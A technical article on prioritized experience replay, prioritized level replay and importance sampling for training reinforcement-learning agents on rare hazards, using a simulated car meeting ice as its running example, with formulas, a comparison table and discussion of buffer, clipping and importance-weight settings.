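# Prioritized experience replay and prioritized level replay for training on rare hazards

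## Replay, levels and the sampling of rare events

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Prioritized experience replay and prioritized level replay are techniques for choosing what the agent practices on. Experience replay reuses stored moments from the agent's past, and the prioritized version most often reuses those the agent predicted badly. Prioritized level replay chooses among whole practice environments and returns to the ones where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster from the data they already had. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) applied a similar idea to environments.

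These techniques are also attractive for training agents that must handle rare disasters. A simulated car may complete thousands of uneventful trips before it skids, and ordinary training samples the skid no more often than any other second of driving. Sampling such moments more often would let the car learn from them sooner. But the techniques favor moments the agent predicts badly, and these may be harmless but difficult, or just noise.

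Engineers met the underlying problem long ago, when they tried to estimate how often a structure fails or a network queue overflows. They used importance sampling, which draws the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives each of them less weight in the average. The method specifies exactly which cases to oversample and how to correct the distortion, so it is a good standard for judging the replay techniques.

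### A car that rarely meets ice

A simulated car learning to drive on country roads receives a state from the simulator at each step (its position, speed, heading and sensor readings). The car chooses an action, such as braking or steering, and the simulator returns a reward and the next state. The state, action, reward and next state together form a transition. The car's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects from some point onward, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of the discount γ, which is usually a little below 1.

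The return isn't known in advance, so the car uses a value function to estimate the return it can expect from each state. It improves these estimates by comparing each prediction with the next one. Suppose the car enters a bend with a predicted value of 20, earns a reward of 1 for progress, and comes out in a state whose predicted value is also 20. With γ at 0.99, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 20.8, so the prediction for the bend was 0.8 too low. This difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error, defined as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value predicted for the current state. The learning algorithm then moves the prediction a small part of the way toward 20.8.

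On another day the car hits ice in the bend, slides off the road and receives a reward of −1,000. The drive ends there, so there is no next value to add, and the TD error is −1,020.

The simplest agents make one update from each transition and then discard it. Many others keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and train on samples from it. The Atari-playing agent that Schaul and colleagues used as their baseline kept its latest million transitions and drew 32 at a time, uniformly at random. Each transition was drawn about eight times on average. Uniform sampling preserves proportions, so if one stored transition in a million shows a skid, about one training example in a million will too.

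A level is one configuration of the environment, here a particular road with its bends, slopes and weather. A simulator can generate any number of levels, nearly all of them free of ice, and a trainer can choose among levels as well as transitions. A hazard is a rare state, transition or level in which the agent can incur a severe loss. In this example, the frozen bend is a hazardous state, the skid is a hazardous transition, and the icy road is a hazardous level.

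Suppose a car meets ice on one drive in 10,000, and the current policy loses 1,000 on each of those drives and nothing on the rest. The one-in-10,000 rate comes from the base distribution, which is the frequency of each case before anyone changes the sampling. In this example, those are the frequencies the finished car will meet in deployment.

### The importance-sampling identity

The mean loss per drive is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. It could also be estimated by averaging the losses from ordinary simulated drives, but about one drive in 10,000 would have a loss of 1,000 and the rest would have a loss of zero. The variance of a single drive's loss is about 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, so its standard deviation is about 10, a hundred times the mean. The standard error of the average is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of drives. Reducing it to 0.01 therefore takes (10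 / 0.01)² = 1,000,000 drives, of which about a hundred meet ice.

The rarer a hazard is, the more samples it takes to estimate its probability, roughly in proportion to its rarity. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022), estimating a failure probability μ to within a relative error r takes more than (1 − μ) / (μr²) samples. For a probability of one in a billion and a relative error of 10 percent, that is 10¹¹ samples.

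Importance sampling replaces the base distribution p with a sampling distribution q under which the hazard is common, and multiplies each observed loss f by the importance weight p/q. The identity behind it is

E_p[f] = E_q[f·p/q]

where E_p is the average over cases from p and E_q the average over cases from q. It holds because the right-hand side, written out, is the sum over all cases of q · f · (p/q), and the q cancels. The one condition is that q must give some probability to every case that contributes to the left-hand side.

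If the simulator instead puts ice on half of all drives, the exposure ratio, which is the share of hazards in the sample divided by their share in the base distribution, is 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000. An icy drive gets the weight 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so it contributes 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2 to the average, while a dry drive still contributes 0. With half the contributions at 0.2 and half at 0, the mean is 0.1, the same as under the base distribution, and the standard deviation is also 0.1. A standard error of 0.01 now requires (0.1 / 0.01)² = 100 drives.

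Going further and putting ice on every drive would make each drive contribute exactly 0.1, so a single drive would give the exact mean. This is a special case of a general result, which LLorente and Martino (2025) derive in a few lines in *Optimality in importance sampling*. The weighted loss f·p/q has the same mean whatever q is, so q affects the variance only through the mean of the squared weighted loss. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so this mean square is at least (Σ p|f|)², which does not depend on q. It equals that minimum exactly when |f|·p/q is the same for every case, that is, when q is proportional to p|f|. If f never changes sign, the variance is then zero.

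The ideal distribution is p|f| divided by its total, but for a loss that is never negative, that total is the number to be estimated, so the ideal can only be approximated. Even a rough approximation helps a good deal, as the factor of 10,000 in the car example suggests.

The ideal share of icy drives depends on both factors in p|f|. Suppose each dry drive costs 1 in fuel and wear. Icy drives then contribute 0.1 to a total mean cost of about 1.1, and their ideal share drops from 100 percent to about 9 percent. Keeping the share at one half would require about 8,100 drives for the same precision, because dry drives now account for most of the cost and there would be too few of them. More exposure to a hazard is therefore not always better, even when the hazard costs a thousand times more than an ordinary drive.

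Sampling in the wrong direction is much worse. If some kind of ice comes up ten times less often under q than on real roads, each occurrence carries a weight of 10, and the million drives become ten million. *Importance sampling*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Arizona, warns that the variance can even become infinite, and that the usual estimate of the variance may not reveal the problem because it relies on the same uneven weights. The notes also include an example where the method works very well, estimating how often a random walk that drifts downward by 1 per step on average leaves the interval from −5 to 10 at the top. A million ordinary samples produced no such exit, but a million reweighted samples from a walk without the drift gave a probability of 6.74 × 10⁻¹⁰, with an error margin of about 5 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal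 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reweighting to estimate the probability of language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion.

### Raising the rate of a known event

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) brought these techniques into reinforcement learning. In every state of the simulator, there is a small probability that a rare event occurs regardless of the agent's action, such as a network link failing or a gust of wind rolling a robot over. The designer knows which states count as rare-event states and the true probability of entering them, and can change how often the rare event occurs in simulation. The rest of the simulator's dynamics can remain a black box.

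The agent learns the value function of a fixed policy. At each step in the car example, the simulator samples whether ice appears, using the current simulated rate. If ice appears, the algorithm sets the weight to the true rate divided by the simulated rate; otherwise, it uses the true probability of no ice divided by the simulated probability of no ice. To get the TD error, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted next value, multiplies the sum by the weight, and subtracts the current prediction. It uses this error to update the value function.

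The algorithm also adjusts the simulated rate of the rare event. For each state, it keeps one running average of how much the rare event contributes to the state's value and another of how much everything else contributes. The new rate is the magnitude of the first average divided by the sum of both magnitudes, which approximates p|f| as closely as a single adjustable rate allows. A floor and a ceiling keep the rate away from 0 and 1, so neither kind of transition disappears from the data.

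Frank and colleagues tested their algorithm on small random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001. It had a smaller error than the ordinary TD method, even though they gave TD 2,300 times as many transitions. It did nearly as well as an older algorithm that knows and controls every transition probability.

Their larger test was a simulated telecommunications network joining ten North American cities by nine links. It had no spare routes, so any broken link cut off some traffic at great expense. Each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm raised the daily probability of at least one failure from 0.00896 to 0.155, equivalent to each link failing every 54 days. These figures imply a 17-fold increase, but nine independent links each failing once in 1,460 days would give a starting probability of about 0.006, so the true increase may be nearer 25-fold. The algorithm's value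 estimates converged quickly, while those of the ordinary method fluctuated widely and reached the same answer only on much longer runs.

These results all concern evaluating a fixed policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, a master's thesis that extends the paper, Frank (2009) also let the agent improve its policy by designing the ten-city network itself. The advantage then vanished, and the learning curve was almost identical to that of SARSA, a standard algorithm without rare-event sampling. The agent first built far too many links and only later pruned them. A broken link does almost no harm in a network with plenty of spare routes, so for most of training the link failures were rare but no longer mattered, and tuning their rate could not help. How dangerous an event is depends on the policy as well as the environment, so p|f| changes as the agent learns.

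### Learning the sampling distribution

*OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) is designed for a policy that keeps changing. The simulator has environment variables, such as wind speed or friction, that the trainer can set but that chance decides in the real world. Nobody has to specify in advance which settings are dangerous, because OFFER learns a sampling distribution over these variables alongside the policy, alternating between two updates after each simulated drive.

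One update improves the policy with a policy-gradient step, which estimates which way to shift the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. OFFER multiplies that estimate by the importance weight of the whole drive, which is the product, over all its steps, of each new state's true probability divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Penalties in rare drives may be a thousand times larger than in normal ones, so no single step size suits all the parameters. OFFER therefore rescales each parameter's step by an estimate of the local curvature.

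The other update adjusts the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Here f is a drive's contribution to the policy update rather than the loss. A drive is sampled more often when it is both probable enough and influential enough to change that update substantially.

The main test was a version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With probability 0.01, the landscape shifted sideways, which changed when the car should reverse, and all penalties rose a thousandfold. Ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress in reducing its overall penalty because it improved only on the normal episodes, which made up nearly all of its data but hardly affected the total. OFFER came to sample the rare event about 80 percent of the time and cut the overall penalty substantially, but it learned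 more slowly on normal episodes. When the car could not observe which landscape it was in, OFFER sampled the rare event about 90 percent of the time, and its performance on normal episodes soon caught up because the two situations were similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

In a harder variant, the event required two separate triggers, and slippery and jittery conditions served as distractions. OFFER raised the probability of both triggers, while its settings for the distractions varied between runs. A simulated robot arm that was occasionally close to a wall learned to avoid the wall with OFFER but not with the baseline.

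This result contrasts with Frank's for a changing policy, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. A network agent can make link failures harmless by adding spare links, whereas no driving policy in the modified mountain car removes the thousandfold penalty, so the rare event matters throughout training. OFFER may have succeeded as much for that reason as because of its adaptive sampling. Its rare events were also relatively frequent. OFFER updates the sampling distribution using sampled drives, so a search that starts at the natural rate must sample the event before the update can make the event more likely. That takes about 100 drives at a probability of 0.01, and about 10,000 in the ice example.

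Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under certain conditions, one of which is that the sampling distribution gives every possible event a nonzero probability. If those conditions hold, a poor sampling distribution only slows convergence. The optimum is for average return, with no extra aversion to catastrophe. After the importance weights correct for the sampling, a crash counts only as its penalty times its true probability.

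### What replay puts in place of p|f|

Both methods need a simulator whose randomness the trainer can control. They also need the true probabilities to compute the weights, and both requirements are hard to meet. Corso and colleagues note that many simulators can sample the next state but cannot evaluate its probability. They therefore treat the sources of chance, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, as variables with a known distribution. In an earlier driving study, that distribution came from expert judgment. Any error in it carries over to the estimate. If ice occurs on one drive in 1,000 but the weights assume one in 10,000, the estimate will converge to a mean loss of 0.1 instead of the correct 1, and its standard error will still be small.

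Importance sampling can also change the agent's behavior instead of its environment. In *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling*, Molaei and Paczolay (2026) choose the data-collection policy to minimize the variance of the gradient. This suits rare events that depend on what the agent does, but it cannot make ice more frequent if ice appears regardless of the car's actions.

Replay avoids these demands by working with what the agent has already collected. It can still aim directly at reducing variance. *Adaptive Experience Selection for Policy Gradient* (2020) describes a scheme that samples stored trajectories so as to minimize the variance of the gradient, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased. Prioritized experience replay is cruder and needs less computation. It uses the magnitude of the TD error to approximate how much the agent can learn from a transition. This might work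 because the size of the TD error is one factor of the ideal sampling distribution. Llorente and Martino show that, for an update with many components, this distribution is proportional to p times the length of the update, and in value learning the update is the TD error times a gradient.

But that ideal is for estimating an update, whereas a hazard is defined by the harm it does. Once the car has learned to expect −1,000 from a frozen bend, skidding there produces hardly any TD error, though it does as much harm as before.

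The level methods make a similar substitution. *Prioritized Level Replay* scores each level by the average size of errors built up from TD errors over an episode, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses its scheme of scored replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes level replay as selecting among levels the agent has already encountered, and PAIRED as creating new ones. PAIRED aims for high regret, which is the return the best policy would get on a level minus the return the current policy gets. Regret also leaves out some losses, since it is zero on a road where even the best driver would crash.

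These substitutions make it worth putting the same three questions to every method:

- What does it oversample?
- What does it correct back to?
- Can it reach a hazard it has not met?

Frank and colleagues' algorithm oversamples an event named by a person, in proportion to the event's effect on value, then corrects for its true rate. It can produce the event from the start of training because the simulator has a setting that controls it. OFFER oversamples the environment settings that make the policy update most uncertain, then corrects for their true distribution. It can reach a hazard that nobody listed, but only if some setting of its variables produces that hazard. For example, a simulator that varies only wind and friction cannot produce a deer crossing the road.

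Prioritized experience replay samples surprising transitions more often than their share of the buffer. Its importance weights have the same form as p/q, but they correct back to the frequencies in the buffer, whatever those are. The buffer has no transitions on ice until the car has driven on it.

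## Replaying badly predicted transitions more often

Uniform sampling will rarely return to the car's first skid. Prioritized experience replay adapts prioritized sweeping, a 1993 method for agents that have a model of their environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that whenever the value of a state changes, prioritized sweeping finds every state and action that could lead there. It raises the priority of each by the size of the change multiplied by the probability of that transition, then updates the states with the highest priority first. If the value of the frozen bend falls by 1,020, and the straight before it leads to ice once in 10,000 drives, the priority of the straight rises by about 0.1.

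That product has the same form as p|f|, the ideal sampling distribution for rare events. Schaul and colleagues wanted similar efficiency for agents with no model to supply the probabilities, so they ranked stored transitions by TD error alone. The probabilities still affect sampling indirectly, because the buffer holds more copies of common kinds of transition than of rare ones.

### The algorithm

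The simplest version always replays the transition with the largest absolute TD error. Schaul and colleagues found that this keeps training on a small set of transitions, since errors shrink slowly when a neural network makes the predictions. A transition with a small error on its first visit may wait so long for its turn that the buffer discards it. They therefore draw transitions at random, with better odds for larger errors:

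P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

Here P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i, and p_i is its priority (not to be confused with the base distribution p). The sum runs over the whole buffer. The prioritization exponent α sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling. When α is 0, every transition is equally likely to be drawn, and when α is 1, the probability is proportional to the priority.

Priority can be proportional or rank-based. Proportional priority is the absolute TD error plus a small constant, which gives even a perfectly predicted transition some chance of being replayed. Rank-based priority is 1/rank, with transitions ranked from largest to smallest absolute TD error, so the worst-predicted transition has priority 1 and the next has 1/2.

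Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the new transition with the highest priority currently in the buffer.
2. After every four new transitions, the program draws a batch of 32 using P(i).
3. It computes the TD error of each drawn transition with the network's current predictions and stores the size of that error as the new priority.
4. It updates the network in proportion to each TD error, multiplied by an importance weight that shrinks the steps for oversampled transitions.

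Because of the high starting priority, every transition is very likely to be replayed at least once. With four new transitions per batch, these first replays take up about an eighth of all samples. A new skid enters at the same priority as the dry road that the car recorded a minute earlier, and their priorities differ only after the program has replayed them and measured their errors.

Step 3 changes only the priorities of the drawn transitions, since recomputing a million errors after every update would take far too long. Most priorities in the buffer were therefore computed by older versions of the network.

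Drawing from a million unequal probabilities could also be slow, so the proportional variant uses a binary tree called a sum-tree. Its leaves hold the priorities, each raised to the power α, and every other node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. Suppose four leaves hold 3, 1, 4 and 2. The nodes above them hold 4 and 6, and the root holds 10. To draw a transition, the program picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 5.5. Because 5.5 is more than the 4 in the left node, the program goes right and subtracts 4. The remaining 1.5 is less than the 4 in the next leaf, so it draws the third transition. With a million leaves, each draw takes about 20 such comparisons, and changing a priority means correcting about 20 sums. For a batch of 32, the program divides the total into 32 equal ranges and picks one number in each, which spreads the batch across the buffer.

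The rank-based variant uses an approximately sorted list, which the program sorts fully only once every million steps. It added 2 to 4 percent to the running time, and the sum-tree added about the same amount.

After a coarse search on a few games, Schaul and colleagues chose an α of 0.6 for the proportional variant and 0.7 for the rank-based one. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, because badly predicted transitions produce larger updates.

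### Ten hazards in a buffer of 10,000

For example, a buffer of 10,000 transitions might contain 10 hazards, each with an absolute TD error of 10, and 9,990 ordinary transitions, each with an error of 0.1. Hazards then make up 0.1 percent of the buffer, which is the base distribution here. With α at 0.6, each hazard has a sampling weight of 10^0.6 ≈ 3.98 and each ordinary transition has a weight of 0.1^0.6 ≈ 0.25. Hazards therefore make up 39.8 / (39.8 + 2,509) ≈ 1.6 percent of the samples. A batch of 32 contains about 0.5 hazards on average, compared with 0.03 under uniform sampling, and about two batches in five contain at least one.

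Other settings give very different results for the same buffer:

| Sampling rule | Hazards' share of samples | Hazards per batch of 32 | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 0) | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1 |
| Proportional, α = 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Proportional, α = 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 16 |
| Proportional, α = 0.6, errors clipped at 1 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 4 |
| Proportional, α = 1 | 9.1% | 2.9 | 91 |
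| Rank-based, α = 0.7 | 7.9% | 2.5 | 79 |

In the proportional variant, the exposure ratio can't exceed the ratio of the two errors raised to the power α, which is 100^0.6 ≈ 16 here. To reach an exposure ratio of 100 at the same α, the hazards would need errors more than 2,000 times as large as the ordinary ones. Prioritized replay therefore falls far short of the 5,000-fold increase in icy drives in the importance-sampling example.

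The effect is also temporary, because the error shrinks as the network learns. At the Atari agent's average of eight draws per transition, a hazard whose error stayed at 10 would come up about 125 times. Once the error has fallen to 1, the hazard is drawn only four times as often as an ordinary transition, and at 0.1 it is drawn no more often than one. This is sensible if the aim is to learn a prediction quickly, but a trainer who wants the car to keep practicing on ice needs another way to keep icy transitions in the sample.

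### What the original experiments measured

Schaul and colleagues first tested the idea on Blind Cliffwalk, a row of up to 16 states with two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode without reward, while the right one moves the agent to the next state or, in the last state, earns a reward of 1. The right action alternates along the row, so the agent can't generalize from one state to another. The buffer contained the transitions from every possible sequence of actions. With 16 states, there were 131,070 transitions, and only one earned the reward. Both prioritized variants learned the correct values in far fewer updates than uniform sampling, and the gap grew with the number of states.

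So prioritized replay can pick out one informative transition among 100,000 uninformative ones. But the rare event here was a success, and a rare disaster would affect learning differently. The agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and values a state by its best action. If the last right action earned −1 instead of 1, the agent could still choose the other action there and get 0, so the earlier states would keep a value of 0. Priority would help the agent learn about that one bad action sooner, but much of the speed-up probably came from carrying the reward back along the row, and there would be no reward to carry back. The experimenters also put the rare transition in the buffer themselves, so the agent never had to find it.

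The main test used 57 Atari games, with Double DQN as the baseline, a version of the deep Q-network (DQN) that overestimates values less. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human scores 100 percent, the median score rose from 111 percent to 128 percent with proportional priority and to 113 percent with rank-based priority. The proportional variant beat the baseline on 42 of the 57 games and matched its best median performance in 38 percent of the training time. The final scores come from a single training run per game.

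Some of the games are relevant to rare events. In Battlezone, Zaxxon and Frostbite, the baseline took a long time to make any progress, and prioritization shortened the delay. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must explore for a long time before it finds any reward, so there was almost nothing useful to replay, and every version scored between 0 and 1 percent. The scores are averages over many episodes, so they don't show whether an agent also had fewer disastrous episodes.

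Schaul and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the problem of rare hazards. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and removed 99 percent of the training images of the digits 0 to 4. They left the test images unchanged, so all ten digits remained equally important in the test. One network trained on uniform samples. A second did too, but with its errors on the five rare digits multiplied by 100, which requires specifying the rare classes in advance. A third used prioritized sampling without that information. It made fewer errors than the first and came close to the second. Its errors on the rare digits shrank more slowly than its errors on the others, so it sampled the rare digits more often.

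This result is encouraging for hazards that an agent has met but not yet learned to predict, but the conditions were favorable. The labels were reliable, every rare digit was in the training set from the start, and a rarity of one in a hundred is mild compared with one skid in a million steps. Prioritization was also stronger than on Atari, with α at 1 and no importance weights. All mistakes counted equally, so the experiment tested attention to rare cases but not to especially harmful ones.

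### A common option, but not the default

Prioritized replay is still standard material in 2026. *Learning to Play* (2026) presents it as one of the main extensions of DQN, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a section on why it is "powerful but risky". It was one of six improvements in Rainbow, an influential Atari agent from 2018. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, rank it first of the six by effect on performance. They kept it in their own agent, which beat humans on most of 60 Atari games after less than 12 hours of training on a desktop PC. But they set α to only 0.2, which gives an exposure ratio of 2.5 in the ten-hazard example.

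Newer replay research also often starts from prioritized experience replay. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method with both uniform and prioritized replay, and *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a prioritized buffer by default for the methods it compares. Results in applications vary. In *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026), prioritized replay shortened training and improved the final reward for a controller of power electronics in electric trains. In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), adding the original method to a computer-security agent slowed learning and worsened the results, which led to a modified version.

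Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, call uniform sampling by far the most common approach to replay. They tested prioritization on a 50-state chain with a single reward at the end, where it should have a clear advantage. Prioritization helped when the agent only had to evaluate a fixed policy and could store a separate value for each state. When the agent also had to improve its policy, uniform replay did at least as well, and with neural networks the differences were inconclusive. Frank's network-design agent also lost the benefit of rare-event sampling when its policy began to change.

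*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for simulated humanoid robots. Prioritized replay performed about as well as uniform replay on 29 tasks with many simulators running in parallel, and modestly better when one agent learned 20 tasks together. Maintaining the priority tree also slowed training noticeably.

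Researchers have begun to apply prioritized experience replay to language models, for example in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the priorities used there may disfavor hazards. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) reports a recurring finding that replay works better when it favors recent samples with high rewards. Such a rule would give low priority to a serious failure because its reward is low.

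### Settings that can hide a hazard

An agent may store a hazard and still train on it no more than on anything else. Three ordinary settings can cause this.

**Clipping.** The Atari agents limit rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable. The skid had a reward of −1,000 in a bend where the car expected a return of 20. Clipping the reward to −1 makes the TD error −21, which is then clipped to −1 as well. An ordinary drive through the bend had an error of 0.8, so with α at 0.6 the program draws the skid only 1.14 times as often as that drive. Without clipping, it would draw the skid 73 times as often.

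Clipping the TD error limits both the priority and the size of the update, though a trainer can avoid the limit on priority by computing it from the unclipped error. Clipping the reward changes the task. The car learns that a skid reduces its total reward by 21 instead of 1,020, and by no more than any other accident that ends the drive, however minor. Replaying the skid more often can't correct this, because every replay uses the same clipped reward. Dividing all rewards by a constant would keep their proportions, but ordinary rewards might become too small to learn from easily.

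*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the typical buffer as a fixed-size queue in which new transitions overwrite the oldest. Prioritized replay doesn't change this rule, so even the highest-priority transition is overwritten once it is the oldest. If skids occur at random, once per million steps on average, a buffer of a million transitions contains no skid about 37 percent of the time. That percentage rises as the car gets better at avoiding ice.

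In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied DQN agents on simple problems with states that a good policy would avoid. After an agent learned to avoid a catastrophe, its buffer gradually filled with safe experience, and the network lost its estimate of how bad the catastrophe was. The agent then ran into the catastrophe again, and the cycle repeated. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is stored in the transition and leaves the buffer with it.

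They separately stored danger states, the last few states before each catastrophe, which the program never discards. A second network learns to predict imminent catastrophes from batches that are half dangerous and half safe, and its prediction lowers the value of risky states. On the simple problems, agents with this addition learned to avoid the catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they earned more reward and lost fewer lives. The method requires someone to define a catastrophe in advance.

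Deleting by priority is a weaker safeguard. *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) picks candidates for deletion mainly among low-priority transitions and then overwrites the oldest of them. This protects a skid only until the network predicts it well, when it becomes a candidate for deletion like any stretch of dry road. Favoring recent experience when sampling shortens the memory further. The sampler that Korniak and colleagues recommend draws the newest transition in a full buffer about a thousand times as often as the oldest, so a rare skid is seldom replayed well before it is deleted.

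Rank-based priority depends only on the order of the errors. In the ten-hazard example, it gives the hazards 7.9 percent of the samples, about five times their share under proportional priority, and would do so whether their errors were 0.11 or 1,000. If 100 harmless transitions had an error of 11, just above the hazards' 10, the hazards would drop to ranks 101 to 110 and their share would fall to 0.8 percent. Under proportional priority, it would fall only from 1.6 to about 1.4 percent.

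Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based variant to be more robust because outliers don't affect it. In training on rare hazards, however, the outlier may be the transition that matters most. The two variants performed similarly on most Atari games, and Schaul and colleagues suspected this was because clipping had already removed the outliers. Their comparison therefore gives little guidance for a task in which one error is a thousand times larger than the rest.

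## Setting and annealing the importance weights

Prioritized replay changes what an agent learns as well as how fast it learns. Suppose the car skids on one pass in a thousand through a certain bend. If it replays the skid fifteen times too often, it will learn a value for the bend that suits a much icier road. The program reduces this bias by multiplying each update by an importance weight:

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

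N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. Uniform sampling draws each transition with probability 1/N, so prioritization oversamples transition i by a factor of N · P(i). The exponent β sets how much of this oversampling the importance weight corrects. Every weight is 1 when β is 0. As β increases to 1, the weight becomes 1/(N · P(i)), which is the importance sampling ratio p/q, where p is the uniform distribution over the buffer and q is the prioritized distribution.

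In the ten-hazard example, with α at 0.6, the program draws each hazard 15.6 times as often as uniform sampling would. A hazard's weight is therefore 1 at β = 0, about 0.33 at β = 0.4 and 0.064 at β = 1. The ordinary transitions keep a weight close to 1 throughout.

A transition's average influence on learning depends on how often the program draws it and how much each draw counts. Multiplying the two gives its effective emphasis:

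N · P(i) · w_i = (N · P(i))^(1−β)

The emphasis on the hazards is 15.6 at β = 0, about 5.2 at β = 0.4 and 1 at β = 1. Full correction (β = 1) gives every transition an emphasis of 1 whatever its priority, even if the priority is out of date, so for a given buffer and network the average update is the same as under uniform sampling.

Even with full correction, prioritization changes the frequency and size of the updates. Under uniform sampling, hazards come up rarely, and each update from one is proportional to its error of 10. With prioritization and full correction, hazards come up 15.6 times as often, and each update is proportional to 0.64. Schaul and colleagues argue that this suits neural networks, because a gradient is reliable only near the network's current parameters and one large step can do damage. Taking many small steps lets the program measure the error again along the way.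 The updates also vary less. If all gradients have the same length, the mean squared update falls from 0.11 to about 0.017. The lowest possible value is 0.012, which requires an α of 1.

### Which frequencies the weights restore

The formula uses only N and P(i), so full correction can only restore the frequencies in the buffer. Suppose the trainer sets the simulator to produce ice on a bend in one drive in 100, instead of the real rate of one in 10,000, and a skid carries a penalty of 1,000. A car that can't see the ice in advance will learn an expected penalty of 10 for the bend, although the correct value for real roads is 0.1. Correcting for the simulator's change requires a separate weight, much like the correction for whole levels discussed later. If the buffer has overwritten its last skid, the car will learn an expected penalty of 0 under full correction.

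Even an undistorted buffer is only a sample. If it holds 5,000 passes through a bend where one pass in 1,000 ends in a skid, it will contain five skids on average, but three or seven would not be unusual. The learned cost would then be 0.6 or 1.4 instead of 1.

The importance weights affect what the network finally learns when the same state and action can lead to different outcomes, or when the network is too small to fit everything and must trade one error against another. But if the car can see the ice, and braking there always ends the same way, a large enough network can learn separate values for the icy and the dry bend. Both errors can then shrink to zero, and the weights affect only the speed of learning.

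The buffer's frequencies may not be the right target for importance weighting. In the handwritten-digit experiment, full correction would have restored the training set's frequencies and given the rare digits little weight, although all digits counted equally in the test.

### Normalization and the schedule

A transition that the program almost never draws has a very large weight when it comes up. Schaul and colleagues therefore divide all the weights by the largest one, so weights can only shrink an update. They found this worked better in practice.

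OpenAI's Baselines library divides by the largest weight in the whole buffer, while the Dopamine library divides by the largest in the current batch, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) note in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*. This choice can matter. If one transition in the ten-hazard buffer had an error of 0.0001, its weight at β = 1 would be 63 times that of an ordinary transition. Dividing by the largest weight in the buffer would then make every ordinary update 63 times smaller. Dividing by the largest in the batch would shrink ordinary updates this way only in the rare batch that contains that transition.

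The batch method also has a drawback, which *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) illustrates with a batch of one. The only weight is also the largest, so it always becomes 1 and β has no effect. In larger batches, the correction is slightly inexact because the scale changes from batch to batch.

Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 for the proportional variant and 0.5 for the rank-based one, then raise it linearly to 1 at the end of training. They reason that bias matters most near the end, when the estimates are converging. Earlier in training, the policy and the prediction targets are changing anyway, so they expect a small bias to do little harm.

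If the errors in the ten-hazard buffer stayed fixed, this schedule would reduce the emphasis on hazards from 5.2 at the start to 2.3 halfway through and 1 at the end. Annealing therefore removes the extra emphasis from the objective, although at the end of training the program still draws badly predicted hazards more often and makes smaller updates from them. If a designer added prioritized replay to make the finished car give more weight to ice, this schedule would remove that effect.

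An early version of prioritized replay for the original DQN had no importance weights and instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0. By the end, training follows the buffer's frequencies, as it would with full importance weights, but high-priority transitions no longer get extra exposure.

Raising β also shrinks the average update, much as lowering the learning rate would, because the weights are normalized by the largest weight, which grows with β. If a run becomes more stable toward the end, smaller steps may be part of the reason.

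### What partial correction does to a rare loss

Suppose a fast pass through the bend ends in a skid with probability 0.001, and the car can't predict which passes will. A skid carries a penalty of 1,000 and any other pass carries none, so the true expected penalty is 1. If the car's current estimate is c, it is wrong by 1,000 − c after a skid and by c after any other pass.

With up-to-date priorities and no clipping, the program draws transitions in proportion to |δ|^α, where δ is the TD error. After the weights, the remaining emphasis is proportional to |δ|^(α(1−β)). The average update from a transition is its emphasis times its error, so it is proportional to |δ|^(α(1−β)) · δ. The learned cost stops changing when the rare skids pull it up as strongly as the ordinary passes pull it down:

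0.001 · (1,000 − c)^(1 + α(1−β)) = 0.999 · c^(1 + α(1−β))

At β = 1, the exponent is 1 and the car learns the correct cost, c = 1. With α = 0.6, setting β = 0 gives an exponent of 1.6 and a learned cost of about 13, while β = 0.4 gives an exponent of 1.36 and a learned cost of about 6.

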